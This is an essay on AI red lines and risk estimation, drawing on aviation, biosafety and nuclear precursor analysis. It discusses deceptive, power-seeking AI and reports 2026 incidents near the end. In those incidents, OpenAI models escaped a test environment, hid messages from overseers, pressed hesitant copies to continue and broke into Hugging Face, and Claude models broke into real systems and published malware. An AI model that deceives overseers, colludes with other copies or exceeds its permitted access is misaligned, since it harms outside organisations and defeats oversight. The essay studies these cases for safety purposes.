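In AI policy, a *red line* is something that no developer may do or no system may be able to do, whatever the benefits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks, unless reduced, would be "deemed intolerable", leaving each company to decide where that point is. In September 2025, a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines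 asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

A red line is practical because a regulator can look for a forbidden ability or action without knowing how likely it is to end in catastrophe. A model that copies itself to another computer without permission has crossed the line, even if nobody is hurt. But the regulator still has to decide how much testing is enough. No number of clean tests brings the upper bound on the risk down to zero, so even an absolute ban requires somebody to accept some remaining risk.

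In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argues that a strict precautionary principle would forbid every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk of serious harm. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, a ban on advanced AI could leave the world without a vaccine in a future pandemic, so a regulator who considered only worst cases could find one whether AI was banned or allowed.

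HSE similarly complains that strict limits on individual risk can, in practice, lead regulators to plan for unrealistic scenarios. Regulators then overestimate the danger, alarm the public and spend too much for the safety they gain.

However, Sunstein accepts that when nobody can assign probabilities and one option could end in disaster, it can be reasonable to choose the policy with the least bad worst case, as long as it doesn't cost too much or create comparable dangers. Under that rule, a ban on models that can copy themselves without permission is much easier to defend than a ban on all advanced AI, because a model doesn't need that ability to help design a vaccine.

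## Can the chance of an unprecedented AI catastrophe be estimated?

Unlike a ban on self-copying models, a limit like HSE's can't be applied unless somebody can estimate the risk. Most of the AI risk estimates that have been compared with HSE's limits came from asking people for their opinions. Nobody can check those opinions against past AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any, and their absence so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

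As calculated earlier, ten years without a catastrophe are about 90% likely at a yearly risk of 1% and 99.9% likely at 0.01%. For somebody who began by considering those two risks equally likely, ten quiet years lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to

0.904 / (0.904 + 0.999) ≈ 47.5%

It would take about 300 quiet years to bring it down to 5%.

Years without an AI takeover are stronger evidence against very high estimates of the risk than against lower ones. If the yearly chance of a takeover were 10%, roughly Christiano's figure for the coming year, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be only 35%. But this calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, and the absence of a takeover in 2025 is mostly evidence about the models of 2025.

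### What testing can establish

Software engineers faced a similar problem when aircraft makers began using computers to control flight. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could show that a program met the aircraft regulators' limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, the program would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

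Butler and Finelli argued that engineers could not avoid this testing by having three teams write the program separately. If each version fails once in 1,000 hours and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But engineers would have to prove that the failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli concluded that this would take just as much testing. In earlier experiments, programmers working separately had already made some of the same mistakes, and different companies' AI models also share some mistakes.

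Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered an observer who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate. If the program has run for a time *t* without failing, the observer should put the chance that it runs for a further time *s* at

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

Ten years without a failure therefore justify only an even chance of another ten. A 99% chance of another ten would require 990 years of success. This result is much more pessimistic than the earlier calculation because the observer starts by giving serious weight to very high failure rates. Anyone who wants more confidence needs other evidence, such as how the engineers designed the program. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support a figure like one in a billion. Aviation authorities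 prescribe how companies must write and check software instead of requiring that figure for it.

AI developers can test their products faster than aircraft makers can, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and collect a billion test answers fairly quickly. But those answers may be little help in predicting how the model will respond to skilled attackers, or how it will behave in actual use if it can distinguish that from a test.

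### Forecasting rare outputs

If the test questions resemble real ones, developers can learn about failures too rare to appear in the test. Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A language model writes its answer piece by piece and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Researchers can multiply the probabilities of the pieces in a particular dangerous answer to calculate how likely the model is to give that answer to a query, even if they never see it do so. For broader kinds of behaviour, they can sample many answers to the same query and count how many show the behaviour.

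The method then uses *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that lets engineers estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. Let *p* be the probability of the dangerous answer for the riskiest query in a sample. Larger samples tend to include riskier queries, so *p* rises. Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a regular way, with −ln *p* shrinking by about the same proportion each time the sample grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by 30%:

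| Queries in the sample | −ln *p* for the riskiest query | Chance that this query produces the dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1 in 490 million |
| 1,000 | 14 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 950 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 1 in 120 |

A developer who tried 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no dangerous answers, but could use the first two rows to predict the other three. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested, and for several kinds of behaviour, including help with making dangerous chemicals and attempts by the model to gain power.

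This method improves on the rule of three, which can give only an upper bound when no failures have been observed. But it still assumes that users' queries come from the same mixture as the test queries, and someone looking for a way past the safeguards will try queries unlike those in the test. The pattern could also change beyond the range the researchers checked. A thousandfold extrapolation from 1,000 queries reaches a million, far fewer than ChatGPT receives from its more than a billion weekly users.

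Even a perfect forecast would give the frequency of dangerous answers, not of deaths. Touzet and colleagues make the same point about tests of what models can do, which they regard as inputs to a risk estimate. Estimating deaths also requires modeling what happens after a dangerous answer.

### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers an AI version of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the nuclear industry's step-by-step method. Assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, what it knows and what it can access, and ask how each could contribute to harm. They trace paths forward from the system to society and backward from possible disasters to their possible causes in the system. Then they estimate the likelihood and severity of each path and record their evidence and assumptions.

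The method uses broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, because nobody has the failure records needed for exact figures. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that engineers can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but can't divide a neural network in the same way. An AI system might also fail in a way nobody anticipated. Their framework makes an assessor's reasoning much easier to check, but most of the numbers are still judgements. The bands also widen quickly when assessors combine them. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of all three is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000.

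The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is probably the best-known estimate of this kind for loss of control. Carlsmith divided the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the previous steps had happened.

| Step | Probability | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers become able to build AI that plans, acts strategically and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
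| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems safely than to build unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Modest changes to the six probabilities have a large effect on the total. If each were ten percentage points lower, the total would be 1.6%. If each were ten points higher, with the last capped at 100%, it would be 13%, about eight times as high. Yet few people could defend choosing 40% rather than 50% for the third step. Carlsmith raised his own total to more than 10% within about a year of first circulating the report.

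Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the report, thought that its structure lowered its estimate. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so the more steps an analyst lists, the smaller the product of their probabilities tends to be. A list of steps also covers only one route to disaster. But a vivid story can make people overestimate the probability of every step in it, so the method may not always underestimate the risk.

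Models of AI misuse can draw on more data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a particular kind of attacker, target and technique. Analysts estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. They set a baseline from past attacks, then ask experts how an AI model with a given test score would change each number. Each answer becomes a range of values. A computer draws one value from every range, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times to show how uncertain the total is.

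Researchers have used this method to build a set of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The bioterrorism estimate discussed earlier also gives a probability and a death toll based on what an AI model can do.

A *Bayesian network* represents a problem as a diagram of causes, with arrows showing which ones influence which. It can include defenders as well as attackers, and analysts can update it when new evidence arrives. But it needs a probability of an event for every combination of the event's causes. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, and experts are unlikely to have considered opinions about most of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

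Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and published the results in September 2026. The participants did not agree on which kind of risk model suits which risk. Most current risk models assume that the steps towards a harm are independent, which is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at hiding it. If an attack has five steps and an AI model has a 20% chance of being able to help with each, the chance that it can help with all five is 0.03% if the abilities are independent and 20% if they always occur together. Analysts could estimate how each pair of quantities in a risk model is related, but a model with ten quantities has 45 pairs.

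Workshop participants also noted that analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios, so many current estimates may be lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can help a company decide which danger to tackle first, but it is much less useful for showing that the total risk is below a limit.

The participants found no way to validate a model of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They suggested checking parts of the model, for example by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers and comparing the result with experts' predictions. Some developers of these methods also use language models in place of scarce human experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimates come from systems closely related to the ones being assessed.

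### Once in 1,000 years or once in 33 billion

Biologists had a similar dispute. In 2012 two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, published experiments that altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. Supporters of this gain-of-function research hoped it would help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared an altered virus would escape. In 2014 the US government paused funding for such work on influenza and two coronaviruses while it studied the risks.

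Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated the risk with a simple calculation. American laboratories working with dangerous pathogens at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In models of influenza, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplying the two gave a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, or one pandemic per laboratory every 1,000 to 10,000 years. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026), 14 laboratories were doing this kind of work on bird flu in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate, they would together cause a pandemic about every 70 to 700 years.

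Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), used the same infection reports and concluded that an infection from his own laboratory would spread to others far less than once in 33 billion years. This estimate is about 40 million times lower than the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Risk falls by a factor of | Basis |
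|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, and scale to ten workers | 14 | None of the reported infections involved a virus |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination of workers | 3 | Studies of ordinary flu vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Studies of the drug |
| Infected workers give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some supporting studies |
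| Quarantine | 100 | Contacts fall from about 100 people to one or none |
| The virus spreads less well in people than pandemic flu | 2 | Ferret experiments and judgement |

Together, the three round factors of 10, 100 and 100 lower the estimated risk 100,000-fold. Without them, Fouchier's result would have been once in 330,000 years, which is still reassuring but no longer sounds absurd.

In their 2015 *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every line of Fouchier's estimate. They pointed out that zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years doesn't show that the rate is below 1 in 2,044. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/2,044, or 0.15%, only slightly below their original 0.2%. They called the factor of 10 arbitrary. Workers in the original data often had vaccines and prompt treatment too, so Fouchier had partly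 counted those protections twice. They thought that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker at best five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

Their most important objection was that several of the safeguards depend on somebody noticing the infection. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed. Even if quarantine cuts the chance of spread by a factor of 100 in the other cases, it cuts the average chance by a factor of only about nine, because it does nothing about the unnoticed infection. The unnoticed worker would also get no antiviral drugs. Fouchier had multiplied the safeguards' effects together as if they would fail independently, but an unnoticed infection is a common-cause failure, which disables several of them at once. Three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been even harder to guard against in this way, because staff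 had sent dangerous material out of the high-security laboratory believing it was safe.

Lipsitch and Inglesby have the stronger argument, though their figure was crude. It averaged across many kinds of laboratories and pathogens, and Fouchier was right that his laboratory had unusually good precautions. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, note that none of the 11 infections reported across all American laboratories from 2004 to 2010 spread to anyone else. The two sides were also answering somewhat different questions. Fouchier estimated the risk from one carefully run laboratory, while his critics were worried about everyone who might copy the work.

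The US government hired a company called Gryphon Scientific in the hope that an independent assessment would settle the matter. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethics paper the government commissioned at the same time, expressed the same hope but doubted that numbers alone could decide the policy. Gryphon's draft report, about a thousand pages long, contained a detailed model of how an outbreak would grow, but Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years. According to Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, Gryphon therefore assumed that three infections had gone unreported. This produced an estimate of one pandemic every 750 to 5,000 years from all 100 laboratories together.

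The assumption of three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years was reasonable, because it equals the upper bound that the rule of three gives when no infections have occurred in that time. But despite the modelling, the estimate of absolute risk still depended on an assumed number. Gryphon also put the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic at about 0.4%, far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's 5% to 60%. Klotz, a critic of the research, argued that Gryphon had added an unnecessary step and that its figure was probably 50 times too low.

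The final report was mainly comparative. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told the government's advisers that the aim was to find how much the altered viruses changed the risk compared with natural ones. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explained that the government had also asked for an absolute figure, but too much data was missing. They had found human error to be the main source of risk, yet they knew of only one set of error rates measured in biological laboratories and had to borrow the rest, mostly from aerospace and nuclear power. In their experience, people without an absolute figure were left arguing about how much risk was acceptable.

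Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used Gryphon's figures anyway in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, citing a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in this American research causes a pandemic. They doubled this range to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover other countries. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary", and arrived at a yearly extinction risk between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million.

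Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cite an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is an annual risk 270 to 14,000 times higher than the estimate built on Gryphon's work. This gap suggests that they were right to present all their figures as rough guesses.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

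Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why figures like Fouchier's deserve particular suspicion. Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had calculated that the danger was negligible. Ord and colleagues pointed out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

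P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Fouchier's estimate for his laboratory comes to about 3 in 100 billion a year. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his argument contains a serious mistake, and that in that case the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The full probability is then

0.999 × 3/100,000,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1 in 10 million

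This is more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that he was wrong. If another safeguard cut his calculated risk tenfold, the full probability would hardly change.

For most authors, the chance of a serious mistake is higher than 1 in 1,000. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play no part in the reaction.

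The gain-of-function dispute contains simpler errors. Lipsitch and Inglesby's 2014 paper puts the death toll of a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the inputs it lists give a minimum of 17 million, and Selgelid's paper quotes the mistaken figure from another author. Klotz calculated the chance of a pandemic over ten years of research, but treated it as the chance per year when converting it into an average interval between pandemics, which made the interval ten times too short. Neither error changes the argument much, but errors would have to be much rarer to support a claim of one in a billion.

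The British line, one of the strictest limits, would allow AI to cause extinction about once in 10¹² years. Suppose a developer argues that its model meets this limit, and suppose the yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument were wrong. The model would pass only if the chance of an error were below 1 in a billion. No argument about a system as poorly understood as a large AI model is anywhere near that reliable. Even a yearly limit of 1 in a million would require the chance of an error to be below 1 in 1,000.

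Doubt about the reasoning behind a risk estimate tends to raise very small estimates a great deal and lower large ones only a little. A 5% estimate, for example, falls only to about 4.5% if there is a 1 in 10 chance that the reasoning is wrong and the risk is really 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly write that "uncertainty is not cause for reassurance".

Someone could abuse the argument to make almost anything look dangerous, because the result depends on how high the risk would be if the reasoning were flawed, and that is often a guess too. A flawed safety argument doesn't mean the activity is unsafe. Independent safety arguments also help. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. Physicists could add that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's particles have struck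 the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them, but there is no equivalent evidence for AI.

### Should such numbers influence policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can use physics to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. When neither method is possible, people can only use their judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every published estimate of extinction from AI relies on judgement alone. They think a government that restricts what people may do should give them a reason they could accept, which has to be more than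 somebody else's hunch.

Supporters of forecasting reply that some people's records on earlier questions show good judgement. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such records are little evidence of skill with very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 separate disasters, and the true probability of each is 0.01%. There is a 99% chance that none of them happens. If 1% had been correct, there would still have been a 37% chance that none happened. A record with no disasters would therefore be only weak evidence of a hundredfold error.

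The usual answer is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. Suppose a precaution costs £10 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people. At HSE's old figure of £1.65 million per life, preventing the disaster is worth £1.65 trillion, so the precaution is worth its cost if the yearly chance is above

£10 billion / (0.5 × £1.65 trillion) ≈ 1.2%

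A government that rejects the precaution because of its cost is acting as if the chance were lower than that, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. Governments that refuse to estimate the risk usually end up treating it as zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that the calculation doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But it does make the question easier, because the government needs to know only whether the risk is above 1.2%. If a precaution cost £10 million instead of £10 billion, it would be worthwhile at any risk above about 1 in 80,000, so many people who disagree wildly about the risk could support it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar recommendation, that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

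Numerical estimates also make bad arguments easier to find. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted a quantitative assessment because years of qualitative argument had settled nothing. Fouchier's estimate was probably far too low, but publishing it was useful because it let others identify the factors of 100 and ask what would happen if a worker didn't notice an infection. Nobody could have done that if he had said only that his laboratory was extremely safe.

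Comparisons are generally more trustworthy than absolute estimates of risk. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most. Gryphon could compare altered viruses with natural ones even though it couldn't estimate how often either would escape. Similarly, the forecasters who thought better safeguards would remove most of the extra risk of an AI-assisted epidemic could be right about that even if they were wrong about the epidemic's probability.

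A regulator deciding whether a model's risk is below a fixed limit can't rely on comparisons, though. The yearly estimates for AI extinction or takeover cited earlier range from below 1 in a million to about 10%, which differ by a factor of at least 100,000. A developer could choose an estimate near the bottom of that range and pass HSE's test for individual risk, while a critic could choose one near the top and demand that the developer shut down. Until somebody narrows the range, a numerical limit on catastrophic risk would mostly shift the argument from whether the model is safe to whose estimate to use.

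## Would a catastrophic AI failure allow warnings or a second chance?

Drug regulators can accept a poor risk estimate because they expect to correct it later, as the FDA did with natalizumab. An AI regulator could do the same only if smaller failures came first, or if people could still respond after a big one.

People who think we get only one chance with AI tend to merge three claims: that nobody could undo the disaster, that it would come without warning, and that nobody would be left to learn from it. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, nobody can undo a plane crash, but investigators learn a lot from the wreckage.

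| Event | Could people undo it? | Would there be a warning? | Could anyone use the lesson? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattack | Mostly, apart from any deaths | Probably, since smaller attacks are common | Yes |
| Engineered epidemic | No | Perhaps not until many people are infected | Almost certainly |
| AI takeover | No, by definition | Disputed | Perhaps not, even if people survive |

Engineers can usually restore computers and power supplies after a cyberattack, but any deaths caused by a hospital losing its systems are permanent. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early internet attacks completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded with automated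 testing, faster repairs and payments to people who reported flaws. AI could upset the balance again, and poorly defended hospitals and power grids might suffer badly, but defenders would have another chance.

An epidemic might give much less warning. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagines a "doomsday virus" that is highly lethal but slow to cause symptoms. Suppose infections double every week and symptoms appear ten weeks after infection. By the time 100 people are ill, 100 × 2¹⁰, or about 100,000, have caught the virus. Quarantining the first patients would be far too late to contain it. Still, almost any epidemic would leave survivors who could tighten the rules on laboratories and DNA sales.

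Loss of control is irreversible by definition, but it would not necessarily kill everyone. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk covers any disaster that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, even if human life continues. *Extinction of the human species* also includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover. After the kind of takeover Christiano describes, people might understand exactly what had gone wrong but be unable to do anything about it.

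### The argument for one chance

Bostrom separates disasters that humanity can endure from those it can't. Chernobyl, Bhopal, AIDS and both world wars were endurable, and people developed their habits and institutions for managing risk through disasters like these. With an existential disaster, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Governments would have to anticipate the danger and pay for prevention before anything had happened.

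By definition, an existential disaster leaves no chance to learn from it afterward, but people could still learn from milder disasters. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a species-destroying one. However, he thinks most of the serious existential risks have no such milder version.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that developers can learn a lot from weaker AI systems. He worries about the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system that could kill everybody and would do so if its goals were wrong. After that, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". He thinks researchers would solve the problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

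Yudkowsky gives several reasons why lessons from weaker systems might not apply to more capable ones. A system that cannot overpower its operators provides little evidence of what it would do if it could. A fault that developers have fixed might also return in a more capable system. Once a system can behave well to deceive its developers, later problems become harder to detect. If a system gains that ability when about half of the possible problems have yet to arise, that half will be harder to detect.

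Researchers could try to provoke such problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this would work only if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked in stronger systems.

He acknowledges that the midway point is a guess. His argument also depends on few systems being able to do serious but survivable harm. If abilities grow gradually, some system may try to take control too early and fail, which would be a very clear warning. Yudkowsky expects a hostile system to hide its intentions until it is nearly certain of winning. A very capable system might do so, but it would have to judge its own chances well, and a less capable one could easily get them wrong.

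### The case for gradual learning

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect organisations to give AI systems important responsibilities only after the systems have done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and its maker would redesign it, long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

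They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, partly by using AI to detect it and by examining the inside of a model. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research might show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until more measurements settled the matter. But research could also show that the risk from AI is high, and an asteroid with a 2% chance of impact is worth preparing for while the measurements continue.

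Their alternative to restricting AI is *resilience*, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, strengthen computer networks and build early warning systems. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. A policy of keeping powerful models in a few hands would fail as soon as somebody leaked one, and if everyone relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all.

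In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan writes of catastrophic risks that "We have work to do but we're on track."

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if the technology is not normal. It accepts that Kapoor and Narayanan's policy conclusions may be correct. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan limit their argument from slow adoption, acknowledging that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for businesses to reorganise around AI. For misuse, they rely on resilience instead.

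Resilience is a good answer to cyberattacks and a reasonable one to epidemics. It could make an AI takeover harder but could not reverse one, and some resilience measures might even make a takeover easier. Narayanan and Kapoor favour openly releasing powerful models because defenders could use them too, but they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The case for resilience therefore depends heavily on whether such a system is possible and how soon it might arrive.

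AI developers also argue for learning as they go. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) names "iterative deployment" as a basis of the company's safety work. OpenAI releases models in stages so that it can learn from each one before releasing something stronger. Developers learn partly from misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted malicious operations in seven areas, including biological misuse, over about eight months and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

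A company may also need to withdraw a model that turns out to be much more dangerous than expected, and *Deployment corrections* (2023) proposed planning for this. But withdrawal helps only while the company controls every copy, and staged release doesn't prevent harm that a model causes before its release.

### Learning from accidents that almost happened

Hazardous industries learn from near misses as well as disasters. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential system, run by NASA, where air traffic controllers and pilots from any airline can report mistakes.

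The US nuclear industry also had a warning before the Three Mile Island accident. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and turned off emergency cooling. Little harm followed, because they found the open valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake at nearly full power. They took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

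In 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a programme to find *precursors*, incidents that go part of the way to a disaster without reaching it. Analysts measure how serious each one is by calculating its *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that it would have gone on to damage the core, given what had already failed.

Here is an invented example. A storm cuts a reactor off from the electricity grid. Two diesel generators should start, but only one does. That is enough, and nobody is hurt. The analysts treat the first generator as failed and ask how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too:

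| Remaining safeguard | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Second diesel generator | 1 in 20 |
| Steam-driven cooling pump | 1 in 25 |
| Workers restoring power in time | 1 in 10 |

The conditional probability of core damage is 1/20 × 1/25 × 1/10 = 1 in 5,000. The analysts give the second generator a 1 in 20 chance of failing, even though it started. This is higher than its ordinary failure rate, which might be 1 in 100, because whatever stopped the first generator could have affected the second. With the ordinary rate, the answer would be 1 in 25,000, and the incident would look a fifth as serious.

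The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an incident as a precursor if the resulting probability of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The commission later estimated that this and other faults had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage over the previous year.

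Precursors can also give a rough estimate of how often disasters will happen. Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years without core damage, and the conditional probabilities of all their precursors add up to 0.05. That suggests about one core-damage accident in every 20,000 reactor-years. The rule of three, which uses only the absence of accidents, gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 reactor-years, or about one in 330.

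However, not every small mishap is a precursor. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers took a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. But injuries such as slips and falls had little to do with the faults that caused the explosion. Similarly, the number of people a chatbot has misled may be of very little use for estimating the chance that a model will escape.

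### The incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI systems went part of the way towards loss of control. In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were taking a difficult cybersecurity test. Most of the trouble involved the 198 of its 898 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. Copies of the main model looked for answers on other companies' computers.

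The copies were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages and began to share discoveries and divide up the work. Some had doubts about breaking into a real company but carried on after another copy told them to, while others refused to take part.

OpenAI could have found out much earlier. The models sent the first unauthorised message on 12 May, and later that month an OpenAI team noticed both unauthorised messages and forbidden internet access. In early July, security staff dealt with an outage that the models had caused and deleted the messages without realising how much they mattered. The models were exchanging messages again within days. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alarm on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

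OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It concluded that its training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and that it had not applied its best monitoring to these tests. That monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. The company now requires this monitoring when it tests or trains its most capable models with access to tools. It also trains models to stop when a task is impossible. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they must pause the activity.

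OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

After OpenAI disclosed what had happened, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it later found a fourth. In each, a testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the internet. Claude then broke into real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

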